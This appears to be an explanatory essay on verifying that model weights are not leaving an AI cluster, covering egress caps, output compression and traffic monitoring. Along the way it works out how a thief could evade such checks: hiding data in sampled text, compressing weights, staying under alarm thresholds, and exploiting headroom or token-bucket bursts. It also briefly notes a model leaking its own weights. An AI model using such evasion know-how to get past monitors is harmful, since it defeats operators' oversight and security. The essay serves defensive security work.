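# Verifying that model weights and data are not secretly leaving an AI cluster

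## What can leave an AI cluster and what verification can mean

An AI cluster is a group of linked computers that trains a large AI model or runs one for its users. Its most valuable contents are the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training and are enough to run the model. Exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of weights or data out of the cluster. Verifying that none has happened means collecting evidence from network links, logs and the machines themselves that no weights or data have left without authorisation, or that no more than a stated amount could have. This evidence may be for the cluster's operator, a regulator or a foreign government.

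A cluster that serves the public has to send out text all day, and the machines that generate the text also hold the weights, so the operator can't simply block all outgoing data.

Model weights are worth stealing because models are expensive to train and cheap to run. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites a reported $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4, against an estimated half a cent or less to generate about a thousand words once somebody has the weights. Whoever holds a stolen copy can also run it without the developer's safeguards. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

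### How a model writes text

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words (about four tokens to every three words of English). Given the text so far, the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is a setting. Near zero, almost all the probability goes to the top-scoring token; higher values spread it out.

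The software then draws one token at random. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes two common ways of doing this. The simpler one uses running totals of the probabilities. For example, if the text so far is "The sky is" and the model gives "blue" a probability of 0.6, "grey" 0.3 and "clear" 0.1, the running totals are 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0. The software generates a random number between 0 and 1, say 0.72, and picks the first token whose running total exceeds it, which is "grey". It adds "grey" to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

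A formula computes the seemingly random 0.72 from the sampling seed, a number that fixes all the random choices in a response, so the same model with the same text and seed should produce the same response again. In practice, a different token occasionally comes out because computers round their sums, the rounding depends on the order of addition, and that order changes with how busy the machine is. Replay verification, which recomputes a logged response on a trusted machine and compares the tokens, relies on these differences being rare.

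### The parts of a cluster and the routes out

Four parts of a cluster matter here. The accelerators, mostly graphics chips, do the arithmetic and hold the weights in memory while the model runs. Storage holds the master copy of the weights, training data, logs and checkpoints (snapshots of the weights saved during training). The API gateway is the server that passes users' requests to the accelerators and sends back the responses. Administrators use a management network to install software, restart machines and read error reports.

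Egress is all data leaving the cluster over its network links, not only responses to users. Data can also leave without using the network. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* distinguishes between weights leaving physically, such as on a hard drive carried out of the front door, and weights leaving through the internet connection.

| Route | What could leave | Does a check on responses cover it? |
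|---|---|---|
| Responses to users | Anything hidden in the text | Yes |
| Logs and error reports | Prompts, outputs, fragments of memory | No, unless they pass through the same check |
| Checkpoints and backups | Complete weights | No |
| Administrator sessions | Any file the account can read | No |
| Side channels (such as timing or power use) | Usually a trickle of bits | No |
| People | Passwords, documents, know-how | No |
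| Hardware | Drives or whole servers | No |

The single "yes" in the table reflects a real limit in coverage, not just how the table is divided. Rinberg and colleagues, whose method is among the most developed checks on outputs, assume that the API gateway is the only way out of the machines that run the model. They exclude timing attacks, uploads through a developer's laptop and physical theft of the device. They also exclude a model that reveals its own weights as intended behaviour, so even the row marked "yes" has a gap.

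RAND's catalogue gives an idea of how many threats a check on responses would not cover. It lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories, from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, extortion, planted job candidates, armed break-in and military takeover. Most are ways of getting in or getting access, and an attacker would combine several. One entry is "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data", so an operator could inspect every response perfectly and still have the model stolen from a forgotten backup. Checking responses is worthwhile because that route must stay open and carries an enormous volume, but the other routes also need ordinary security.

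### Bits, entropy and capacity

We measure how much information has left a cluster in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Entropy is the average number of bits needed to record a random outcome. For outcomes with probabilities $p_i$ it is $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A bent coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of about 0.47 bits per toss, because most tosses go as expected. An efficient code can record a thousand tosses of the bent coin in about 470 bits.

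Capacity is the highest rate at which a channel can carry information reliably. Suppose Alice sends Bob a message by laying out a row of coins, heads for 1 and tails for 0. If nobody touches the coins, each carries 1 bit. If someone turns over 11% of them at random, and neither Alice nor Bob knows which, the capacity falls to $1 - H(0.11)$, or about half a bit per coin. Alice can still get a message through intact, but she needs about two coins for every bit.

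The same two quantities apply to a model's text. In the example above, the choice between "blue", "grey" and "clear" has an entropy of about 1.3 bits. Normally the model makes that choice at random. In steganography, which hides a message inside content that looks ordinary, the message determines the choice instead. Rinberg and colleagues build on a known result that no such scheme can carry more information than the entropy of the output it imitates, and they note that schemes for language models come close to that limit. The randomness that makes responses varied therefore also limits how much a thief can hide in them, and a defender can measure it.

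### Why a verifier can offer only a bound or a probability

An inspector can observe a theft but not the absence of one, since a month of normal-looking traffic is equally consistent with no theft and with data hidden too carefully for the inspector's tools to detect. In conventional spying, according to RAND, most intrusions by advanced and persistent attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed also said that the vast majority of top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public.

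There are two useful things an inspector can say instead. One is a detection probability. Suppose a theft requires tampering with 300 responses, and an inspector checks 1% of all responses, chosen at random. The chance that the check misses all 300 is $0.99^{300}$, about 5%, so the thief gets caught 95% of the time. (This assumes that the check always recognises a tampered response when it sees one, which is generous.)

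The other is a bound: no more than N bits left, under these assumptions. Rinberg and colleagues make this precise with a game. A random string of $n$ bits stands in for the weights. An attacker inside the cluster writes a response meant to carry the string. A warden flags the response or lets it through, and if it gets through, an accomplice outside tries to rebuild the string. The warden's policy is $(\alpha, \varepsilon)$-exfiltration secure if it meets two conditions:

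- It flags an honest response with probability at most $\alpha$, the false-alarm rate.
- No attacker succeeds with a probability more than $\varepsilon$ above $2^{-n}$, the chance of guessing the string blind.

The first condition is there because a warden that flags everything would stop all theft, along with the business.

Under a policy of this kind, an attacker can either move a lot of data and get caught or stay below the threshold and move it slowly. The paper proves a limit on slow exfiltration and describes this as the best guarantee anyone can prove without assumptions about when and how often the attacker acts.

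The bound also assumes that the machine doing the checking is trustworthy, the logs reveal any tampering, the choice of responses to check is unpredictable, and side channels are closed. If any of these assumptions fails, the mathematics still holds, but N no longer applies to the cluster. The assumptions therefore deserve more scrutiny than the number.

### Why size matters

The large size of model weights helps defenders. The files a spy usually wants, such as emails or source code, are small enough to slip out unnoticed. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* points out that a thief who sends weights out through a cluster's normal traffic would have to control a substantial fraction of it. That traffic is also fairly predictable, since it is mostly text from a known model.

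The volume of legitimate traffic helps an attacker. Users expect to make a vast number of calls to the model every day, and Rinberg and colleagues estimate that providers must often let hundreds of gigabytes of data in and out daily.

This section uses a running example adapted from theirs. A cluster holds a model with 1 TB of weights (a terabyte is $10^{12}$ bytes, or $8 \times 10^{12}$ bits) and sends users 1 TB of text per day, which is $5 \times 10^{11}$ tokens at 2 bytes per token. The time to exfiltrate data is its size divided by the rate at which it can leave. A thief who could use every outgoing byte would need one day to steal the weights. With 1% of the traffic, the theft would take 100 days, and with 0.1% it would take 1,000 days, or about 2.7 years.

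Rinberg and colleagues sort thefts by speed:

- **Fast.** The weights are gone before a human can react. Their example is 10,000 compromised servers that each send one ten-thousandth of the weights. In the running scenario that is 100 MB per server. An alarm that rings afterwards is no help here, but an egress cap, an enforced upper limit on egress per unit of time, could be.
- **Intermediate.** The theft takes days or weeks, so a security team that notices it has time to cut it off.
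- **Slow.** It takes months or years, by which time the model may no longer be worth having.

Most methods for checking outputs are meant to push a thief from the first two categories into the third. How much this helps depends on how fast a model loses its value. A model two years out of date may be nearly worthless to a commercial rival but nearly as useful as ever to somebody who wants a model without safeguards. Pushing a thief into the "slow" category therefore does more to protect revenue than to prevent misuse.

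None of this protects small secrets. The table below gives the time to exfiltrate four items in the running scenario, with illustrative sizes for the middle two. A fine-tuning adapter is a small set of extra weights that specialises a large model for a task, and is of little use without that model.

| Stolen item | Size | Using all of the traffic | Using 0.1% of the traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 32 bytes | 3 microseconds | 3 milliseconds |
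| Private document | 100 KB | 9 milliseconds | 9 seconds |
| Fine-tuning adapter | 100 MB | 9 seconds | 2.4 hours |
| Full model weights | 1 TB | 1 day | 1,000 days |

A limit on outgoing data that keeps the weights in for years still lets a document out in seconds. A whole training set can be larger than the weights (GPT-4's was rumoured to exceed 10 TB), but one patient's file from a training set is tiny. Some secrets can also leave without a network. RAND notes that an engineer could memorise a model's architecture, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) makes the same point about research know-how, some of which a person can pass on in a brief conversation. Volume limits therefore help protect large objects, while smaller secrets need access controls.

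### RAND's security levels and the assessments of December 2026

How much protection is enough depends on who is trying to steal the model. The usual yardstick is the scale of five security levels in RAND's 2024 report, which defines each level by the attackers a system could withstand:

- **SL1:** amateurs.
- **SL2:** professional hackers making moderate-effort or untargeted attempts.
- **SL3:** cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees.
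- **SL4:** most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies.
- **SL5:** most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

Controls on what leaves the cluster become much stricter at the highest security levels. Hardware-enforced limits on output rate first appear at SL4, and SL5 calls for keeping the weights on a completely isolated network except in production use. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since published a first revision of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. By contrast, in *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), RAND breaks SL3 down into 262 controls and considers them feasible within six to 12 months. Rinberg and colleagues present their output checks mainly as a way to get from SL3 to SL4.

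On December 4, 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not independently verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). OpenAI replied that it used multiple layers of protection, and Anthropic said that defending against state-backed attackers needed more investment, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). The Israeli news site ynet adds that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks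 while it tightened security, and that the Financial Times report contained no evidence of theft by Chinese hackers.

The rating is plausible despite its anonymous sources, because Anthropic had already conceded much of it. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put sophisticated insiders and the most advanced state attackers outside the scope of its protections and said that no frontier developer could stop them, according to a security blogger's reading of the document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). Such a company needs to plan for a state-backed intruder who already controls a server that holds the weights, which is the case that checks on outgoing data address.

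Anthropic has done some of that planning. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes setting the company's clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and cutting the number of accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights. The August report also lists limits on egress bandwidth among ten controls that protect the weights. The public version redacts caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so an outsider cannot tell whether the egress limits have a redacted caveat.

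## Capping the rate of outbound data

The limit on egress bandwidth is the easiest of the ten controls on Anthropic's list to reason about. If the only cable out of a cluster can carry 100 GB a day, an intruder cannot take more than that through it, even with every password, control of every server and every alarm silenced. The cap fails only if the intruder also reaches the device that enforces it, and that device can sit outside the cluster and have no other function. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, 2026) estimates that the device needs fewer than 200 lines of code, or none where the capacity of the wire sets the limit. An outside inspector could realistically check a device that simple.

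### Time to exfiltrate under a cap

Suppose the weights take up $M$ bytes and the cap permits $R$ bytes a day. In $t$ days, at most $Rt$ bytes can leave. The thief has to share the link with honest traffic, so only a fraction $s$ of this is available for stolen data. The thief can also shrink the weights before sending them. If they shrink by a factor of $k$, there are $M/k$ bytes to move, and the theft finishes when $sRt = M/k$. Solving for $t$ gives the time to exfiltrate:

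$$T = \frac{M/k}{R \times s}$$

The defender chooses $R$ and knows $M$. Both $s$ and $k$ depend on the thief, so a cautious defender assumes $s = 1$, meaning the thief can use the whole link. In the running scenario, $R$ can't go below the daily 1 TB of text, so $T$ is the one day worked out earlier. With $k = 16$, only 62.5 GB has to leave, and $T$ falls to 1.5 hours. For a thief limited to 1% of the traffic, $T$ falls from 100 days to a little over six.

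The cap sets a certain limit on how many bytes can leave, but published experiments give only rough estimates of how many bytes make a usable copy of the model. The compression ratio of 16 comes from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). It reports shrinking a small model with 1.5 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) to 1.15 bits per parameter, which is a ratio closer to 14 when counted from the usual 16 bits. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, fell from 56.5% to 54.9%, where blind guessing gets about 25%.

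A model with 7 billion parameters did worse. At about 1.5 bits per parameter, its score dropped from 70.5% to 48.5%, and even at 3 bits, roughly fivefold compression, it lost five points. Brown and colleagues put much less effort into restoring this model after compression, so the result doesn't show that bigger models compress badly, and they suspect the opposite. But their larger compression ratios, of 100 and 160, are extrapolations. For those, they measured how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-parameter model matched the originals, without running the full tests of whether the model still worked.

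The achievable compression also depends on the starting format. Many operators already run their models at 8 bits per parameter, or even 4. If the 1 TB in the running scenario is an 8-bit copy, it is already half the size of a 16-bit copy, so a "16-fold" compression shrinks it only eightfold and $T$ is three hours. Sixteen is a reasonable number to plan around because it has some evidence behind it and errs on the side of caution, but it is not a measurement of a large commercial model.

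### A data centre built around one cable

In February 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, described how a developer might build a data centre around such a cap. An inner data centre holds the weights and generates the text, while an outer one deals with users and holds nothing the developer would much mind losing. Prompts don't count towards the cap because they travel inwards. This helps a great deal, since language models read far more text than they write. Much of what they write can also stay inside. If the model produces five drafts and sends the best, the other four never leave the inner data centre, and neither does reasoning the user doesn't need to see. Researchers who use the model heavily could work in an intermediate building next to the inner one, with its own limit on outbound data.

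The inner building has thick concrete walls, a metal cage that blocks radio signals and a single entrance for people, power and data. Guards search and scan everyone who leaves. On the outgoing fibre, optical splitters copy the signal to several independent byte counters. Greenblatt proposes making some of them by an unusual manufacturing process, so that one hidden flaw couldn't disable them all, and keeping them off the internet, with only a screen for staff to read. A thief would have to defeat every counter, because one working counter is enough to raise the alarm. The cable should also be physically unable to carry the weights out quickly, in case the counters fail.

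Greenblatt gave this scheme about a 25% chance of preventing attackers, fairly cheaply, from getting the weights unless they physically breached the building. He put the chance that compressing outputs and limiting uploads would be a useful line of defence, even without a strong guarantee, at about 60%. He said he was no security expert and had spent 30 to 50 hours thinking about the subject. His estimates are one thoughtful person's guesses, useful mainly because they separate strong prevention from useful defence, which are easy to confuse.

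Greenblatt more ambitiously hoped that a model might send out less data over its whole working life than its weights contain. The developer could then set a lifetime limit that made the theft impossible, whereas a daily cap only slows it. The argument starts from a rule of thumb known as Chinchilla scaling, under which the most efficient way to train a model uses about 20 tokens of text per parameter. A developer who expected a model to generate vastly more tokens than it was trained on would do better to spend the money on training a better model, so the number generated should stay within a factor of 10 or 100 of the number used in training. If the two numbers were equal, the model would generate 20 tokens per parameter. Greenblatt hoped to compress text to 0.1 bits per token, which would reduce this output to 2 bits per parameter, well under the 8 or 16 bits used to store each parameter.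 With ten times as much output, the total would be 20 bits per parameter, which is more than the weights contain.

He then worked through an example for GPT-6, which was hypothetical at the time. He assumed that GPT-4's weights were about 1 TB and that the size grew tenfold with each generation, which gives 100 TB for GPT-6. For the output, he imagined the model writing a short book of 100,000 tokens for every person on Earth, or $8 \times 10^{14}$ tokens in total. At 0.1 bits per token, that output comes to 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights.

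### The forecast against present volumes

Output has grown much faster than weights. In the discussion under Rinberg's post, one reader collected public figures from 2025 and early 2026. Google was processing about $10^{15}$ tokens a month by July 2025. If a tenth of those were output (the reader's guess, based on figures from a service that passes requests to many companies' models), Google was producing the equivalent of Greenblatt's eight billion books every eight months. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the forecast was for one model and this total covers all of Google's. But the weights are far below 100 TB. Elon Musk has said that his company's models Grok 3 and Grok 4 have 3 trillion parameters, which take up 1.5 to 3 TB at 4 or 8 bits each, and that Grok 5 has 6 trillion. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 mentions "multi-terabyte" weights.

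The reader concluded that a large data centre probably sends out 1 to 10 TB of text a day and holds a model of 1 to 10 TB. The running scenario uses the bottom of both ranges, and its ratio of one day's text to one set of weights is about right. The scenario is itself based on a series of guesses. Rinberg started from the roughly 1 trillion tokens a day that the request-routing service OpenRouter handled in November 2025, assumed that half were output, and guessed that OpenAI produced four times as much. Separate data on OpenAI's API gives some support. The API handled about 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, not counting ChatGPT, and if a tenth of those were output, they came to 1.7 TB a day.

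Greenblatt's GPT-6 would generate 8 tokens over its lifetime for every byte of its weights. The cluster in the running scenario reaches that ratio in 16 days. If its operator could compress text to the hoped-for 0.1 bits per token, the cluster would send 6.25 GB a day. It would then take 160 days to send as much data as the weights contain, or 10 days if the weights were compressed 16-fold. A cluster this busy therefore can't stay within the lifetime limit unless its operator retires models very quickly. These figures don't rule out the more modest hope, the one with the 60% estimate. Spreading the traffic over several sites lowers the cap that each site needs, but this helps only against a thief who has broken into just one of them, because a thief inside ten sites can collect a tenth of the weights from each.

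### Anthropic's controls and the SL5 draft

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls among more than 100 security controls. Most of the others follow established practice at security-conscious companies, but Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes this one as more unusual and experimental. Anthropic reported that setting a limit had forced its staff to find out what data was leaving its systems, which improved detection in other ways. The limit also makes a large transfer stand out, so that security systems can block it.

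The company expected its limits to become low enough over time that stealing the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult, which implies that they were not yet that low in May 2025. It said it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, and that egress limits were a step in that direction. The programme was meant to protect against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. Like the August 2026 report, it left out advanced state attackers, although a cap is most useful against them because they are the most likely to get past the other defences.

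In February 2026, Anthropic included an appendix on weight security in both a company-wide risk report and its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. It still listed egress limits in August. Outsiders need the value of $R$ to compute $T$, but the 2025 description doesn't give it. Withholding it makes some sense because a thief could use it too, but the public then can't tell whether the cap would delay a thief by an hour or a year.

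The cap is central to Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard for SL5, the security level meant to withstand the most capable states. The draft requires each weight enclave (the isolated part of a network that holds unencrypted weights) to have hardware that physically limits its outbound rate. Organisations should set the limit according to the size of the model and the attackers they expect, and it has to hold even if every other control fails and nobody notices the attempt. The draft's main stated assumption is that the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary. An organisation for which this isn't true needs other controls.

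The running scenario fails that test, since one day's text is as large as the weights. The draft avoids the problem by limiting use to the developer's own researchers and AI systems. Its enclaves sit inside a larger network with no external connections. The standard is mainly meant for a company close to automating AI research, which would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. The draft suggests that such a company could send less data out of the enclave by removing the model's reasoning, combining results before sending them, or having the strongest model send only a high-level plan for an experiment, which weaker models outside then carry out. Anything above the limit, such as a copy of the weights for another site, has to travel on encrypted physical media, which could be awkward for training runs that span several sites.

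The SL5 Task Force produced this design as a preliminary draft in March 2026 to give companies the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, on the present path, AI will be automating AI research before anyone reaches SL5. A copy of the model that serves the public would fall outside this design, and its operator would again have a terabyte of text leaving each day.

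### Making honest text smaller

The operator can't set the cap $R$ below the rate customers need, but can reduce that rate by compressing the customers' text. Ordinary text compresses well, and more readily than weights do, so compression allows a lower cap.

The best methods compress data with a language model. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression technique, uses about $-\log_2 p$ bits to encode a token with probability $p$ under the model. In the earlier example, in which "The sky is" continues with "blue" (0.6), "grey" (0.3) or "clear" (0.1), the three words take about 0.7, 1.7 and 3.3 bits. The probability-weighted average is 1.3 bits, which is the entropy of the choice, compared with 16 bits for an uncompressed token.

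The receiver needs the same probabilities to unpack the text, so the same model has to run on both sides of the boundary. It can't be the model that the operator wants to protect. Greenblatt proposes using a weaker one, perhaps an openly available model or an old one whose theft would do little harm. The weaker model's predictions will be slightly off, so the text will take more bits to send. If it gives "blue" a probability of 0.5 and the other two words 0.25 each, the average rises from 1.3 bits to 1.4. To keep this increase small, Greenblatt would train the weak model to imitate the strong one, and also reward the strong one for writing text that the weak one can predict well.

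Greenblatt's target of 0.1 bits per token is below the entropy of most text, but it could in principle be reached if the outer data centre sets the sampling seed and sends it in with the prompt. The outer data centre can then compute the random draws in advance, and the inner one only has to correct the tokens that the weak model would get wrong. Greenblatt wasn't certain which coding scheme would achieve this. In an early experiment published with the proposal, Fabien Roger got below 1 bit per token with small models that always chose their top-scoring token, but the method seemed unlikely to reach 0.1 without further measures. Short messages also carry overhead, since each needs a label to match it to a request. Greenblatt would bundle ten tokens from each of 128 requests into one message, so that a label of 8 or 16 bits covers about 128 bits of compressed text.

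*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) tests three compression methods and reports their compression ratios, meaning the compressed size divided by the original size. For comparison, four ordinary compression programs had ratios of 0.36 to 0.49 on a set of real chatbot conversations.

**Coding with adapters.** On a second set of real conversations, arithmetic coding with Mistral-7B, a small open model, gave a compression ratio of 0.18. The team then trained ten fine-tuning adapters, each on a different topic, and gave copies to both sender and receiver. With the matching adapter, the ratio fell to 0.09, or about 1.4 bits per token. The receiver has to know which adapter to use, but it can choose one from the prompt, which it already has. Choosing this way gave a ratio of 0.10, though the choice was right only 55% of the time. The ratio varied by topic, from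 0.05 for role-play to 0.11 for general chat. The user receives exactly the text the model wrote.

**Succinct rewriting** has the model write its answer, then rewrite it as briefly as it can while keeping enough to show the correct answer. On problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, this lowered the ratio from 0.073 to 0.039, or to 0.034 when the model made ten attempts and sent the smallest. Choosing the smallest version changed accuracy by only a few percentage points. The shorter text is fine for a calculation but less good for a user who wanted the explanation.

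**Question-asking.** A small model, Claude Haiku, attempts the problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. A larger model, Claude Opus, answers them, and Haiku revises its attempt. The questions don't have to cross the boundary because the inner data centre can generate the same ones by running Haiku on the same prompt. Only the answers leave, at one bit each. Together they are 0.0006 to 0.0037 times the size of a full Opus response.

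The table applies these ratios to the running scenario, assuming that the thief can use the whole link and that the operator sets the cap exactly at the compressed volume.

| Method | Ratio | Egress per day | Time to exfiltrate full weights | Time if weights shrink 16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 1 | 1 TB | 1 day | 1.5 hours |
| Weak model | 0.18 | 180 GB | 5.6 days | 8 hours |
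| Weak model with adapter | 0.09 | 90 GB | 11 days | 17 hours |
| Succinct rewriting | 0.034 | 34 GB | 29 days | 1.8 days |
| Question-asking, longest answers to replace | 0.0006 | 0.6 GB | 4.6 years | 104 days |
| Question-asking, shortest answers to replace | 0.0037 | 3.7 GB | 270 days | 17 days |

Rinberg's post gives 20 days for rewriting, by doubling a round figure of 10, but the measured ratio gives 29 days. The ratios come from different kinds of text, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Plain coding on the competition problems gave a ratio of 0.073, or 14 days, so rewriting roughly doubles the time rather than tripling it.

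Comparing the last two columns shows how much the thief's compression offsets the operator's gain. If the weights shrink 16-fold, the operator must compress text to a ratio of 0.0625 just to get back to one day. Rewriting achieves that ratio, at least on mathematics, but adapters fall slightly short.

The question-asking figures are large but have the weakest evidence behind them. Rinberg and colleagues took the problems that Opus could solve and Haiku at first could not, and measured what share Haiku got right after receiving Opus's ten answers. Haiku solved 23% to 72% on the easier sets of problems and 7% to 38% on the harder ones. The 72% is based on 12 problems. Opus could also see the correct answer when it replied, which it wouldn't in real use.

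The team then ran a control in which Haiku answered its own questions, so that no information came from Opus. On simple programming tasks, Haiku recovered 36% of the problems alone and 38% with Opus's help. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, it recovered 6.5% alone and 7.9% with help. On AIME it did better alone. Opus's help made a clear difference in geometry, where Haiku recovered 28% alone and 37% with help, but on most of the tests, most of the improvement came from having Haiku recheck its own work. A service run this way would fail on most of the hard questions that people pay a large model to answer.

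The proposed solution is to fall back on rewriting or ordinary coding whenever question-asking fails. The average ratio then depends almost entirely on the text where it fails. If question-asking worked for 30% of the text and the other 70% went out at a ratio of 0.09, the overall ratio would be about 0.063 and exfiltration would take 16 days, compared with 11 with adapters alone. Making question-asking succeed more often would therefore improve security more than reducing its ratio further. All of the test problems had answers that a computer could check, so it is unclear how well the method would work on an essay or a request for advice.

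All of these schemes except rewriting on its own also require the sender and receiver to compute exactly the same results. If rounding differences give them slightly different probabilities, the receiver can misread a token and then decode everything after it incorrectly. Using identical hardware and software on both sides should prevent this. Otherwise, the sender can restart the code at regular intervals to limit the damage, or add a few bits to keep the two sides synchronized, which increases the size of the message. For question-asking, a neater option is to send the questions in over a one-way link, since inbound data doesn't count towards the cap.

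Adapters look like the best choice for an operator who wants to start now, because they have been tested the most realistically and the customer can't tell the difference. They reduce the data sent to about a tenth of the uncompressed text, but they require running an additional small model on each side.

### Peaks, outages and small secrets

Traffic has peaks, and a cap set at the daily average would cut customers off whenever demand rose above it, so the operator has to leave some headroom. Rinberg responds that this doesn't change the order of magnitude of the time to exfiltrate. That is true if the thief takes over the whole link, since a cap 20% above the average only shortens the time from 24 hours to 20. But a thief who used only the headroom would be harder to notice, because no customer's response would be delayed. In the running scenario, the headroom is 200 GB a day, enough to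 exfiltrate the full weights in five days, or weights shrunk 16-fold in 7.5 hours. If the operator compressed text with adapters and kept the same 20% margin, the 7.5 hours would become about three and a half days.

Rinberg also points to a standard method, called a token bucket, that allows short bursts while limiting the total. (The name has nothing to do with a language model's tokens.) An allowance builds up at a steady rate $r$ to a maximum of $B$, and every byte that leaves uses some of it up, so no more than $B + rt$ bytes can leave over any period $t$. If $B$ were 100 GB, a model compressed to 62.5 GB could leave in a single burst, which would take 50 seconds on a link of 10 gigabits per second. The operator therefore has to keep $B$ well below $M/k$, using a pessimistic value of $k$. A low-bandwidth cable is a good precaution in case somebody sets $B$ wrongly.

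Another reader of the post raised the opposite objection, that the one-day figure is far too pessimistic because someone would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. Someone certainly would, since a thief who uses the whole link has to displace all of the honest traffic. Even a thief who uses a tenth of it for ten days has to interfere with a great many responses. The case $s = 1$ is therefore clearly extreme, though how much a thief could hide in the permitted text without spoiling it is a separate question.

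Rinberg accepts this, and replies that anyone with a better estimate of $s$ can scale the answer. Assuming the worst gives a bound that doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem. The objection also weakens as the weights shrink. A total failure lasting a day would be an international news story, but with $k = 16$ it would last an hour and a half, and the engineers might spend most of that time looking for an ordinary fault. The operator needs $T$ to be longer than the time it takes to notice the theft, understand it and cut the cable. By that test, an uncompressed terabyte a day is uncomfortable, and 17 hours is reasonable for a team that has practised.

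There is no good reply to the objection that small secrets, such as the key and the document timed earlier, could still leave under a cap. Fine-tuning adapters are an intermediate case, because small organisations often run a public model with a private adapter, and they send out much less text. Rinberg estimated from about 20 colleagues that a team of that size sends out 5 GB a week, or 0.7 GB a day. At that rate, an adapter of 10 to 200 MB could leave in between 20 minutes and seven hours. At a rounder 1 GB a day, a 100 MB adapter would need 2.4 hours. Coding the team's text with the team's own adapters would extend that to about a day, and rewriting the text would extend it to about three days. The delay is worth having, but it is days at best, and the adapter might stay valuable for years.

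The arithmetic also covers only text. A 1 MB picture is as large as half a million tokens, so a service that sends out pictures, speech or video needs a much higher cap, and methods for compressing text won't shrink those outputs. The operator could at least generate the pictures on separate machines that never hold the language model's weights, and keep the tight cap for the machines that do.

A cap does not stop an intruder who leaves the weights in place and runs the model on the developer's own machines. Greenblatt thinks this is considerably less bad than theft because the developer can end it by regaining control of the cluster, but it could still cause serious harm. He also considers an intruder who uses the cluster to train a smaller imitation of the model, which would be easier to steal. This would occupy many chips for a long time, and he expects it would be very hard to do unnoticed.

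## Monitoring traffic and inspecting outputs

A cap limits how much data can leave a cluster, regardless of what the data is. Monitoring is meant to distinguish stolen data from legitimate traffic, so that the operator can stop a theft well before it reaches the cap. Outgoing messages go through several checks in sequence, starting with those that use only addresses and sizes. Later checks examine the text itself, which takes more computation and requires much more trust in the machine that runs them.

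### Destinations and volumes

The outermost check is a list of permitted destinations. A firewall reads each connection's destination address and drops the connection unless the address is on the list. Anthropic's policy of blocking outbound traffic by default works this way. The check stops the simplest kind of theft, in which an intruder connects a server directly to an outside machine and copies the files across. It doesn't help if the thief can receive data at a permitted address, and a public AI service has to send text to anyone who opens an account.

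The operator can also check flow records. For each connection, a router logs the two addresses, the start and end times and the number of bytes sent each way, but none of the content. Software compares these records with a baseline, the pattern of traffic in previous weeks, and raises an alarm if the difference is too large. This catches sudden bulk transfers and servers that contact unfamiliar machines. It can also catch beaconing, the regular short messages that malicious software sends to its controller.

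The baseline has to allow for ordinary variation in traffic, and a thief can hide a transfer within that allowance. Suppose the running scenario's 1 TB of daily traffic has a standard deviation of 50 GB, and the alarm sounds at three standard deviations (150 GB) above the average. If the variation follows a bell curve, legitimate traffic will set off the alarm about once every two years. But a thief could add just under 150 GB on an average day without setting it off. At that rate, moving the full weights would take about a week, and moving weights compressed 16-fold would take about ten hours.

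Watching each server separately makes a theft from one server stand out more, but more comparisons mean more false alarms. With 1,000 servers and a check every hour, the same rule would produce about 32 false alarms a day, so the operator would have to raise the threshold. If a slow theft was already under way when the operator measured the baseline, the baseline will include the theft's traffic.

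### Where encryption has to end

Firewalls and flow monitors can work on encrypted traffic, but the remaining checks can't. Good encryption makes any message look like random bytes, so nobody without the key can tell an encrypted reply from an equally long encrypted piece of the weights. The servers that run the model therefore have to send their responses to the monitor unencrypted. The monitor, or a machine beyond it, then encrypts them before they go to the customer.

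This means one device reads every customer's conversations, including medical, legal and commercial secrets. An automated filter can discard what it reads, but a person has to review the messages it flags, and any log the operator keeps for later checks is itself worth stealing.

The monitor is also harder to trust than the byte counter that enforces a cap. It parses messages and runs a language model, which requires far more code, and its input comes from servers an intruder may control. A flaw in its software could let the intruder take over the monitor too.

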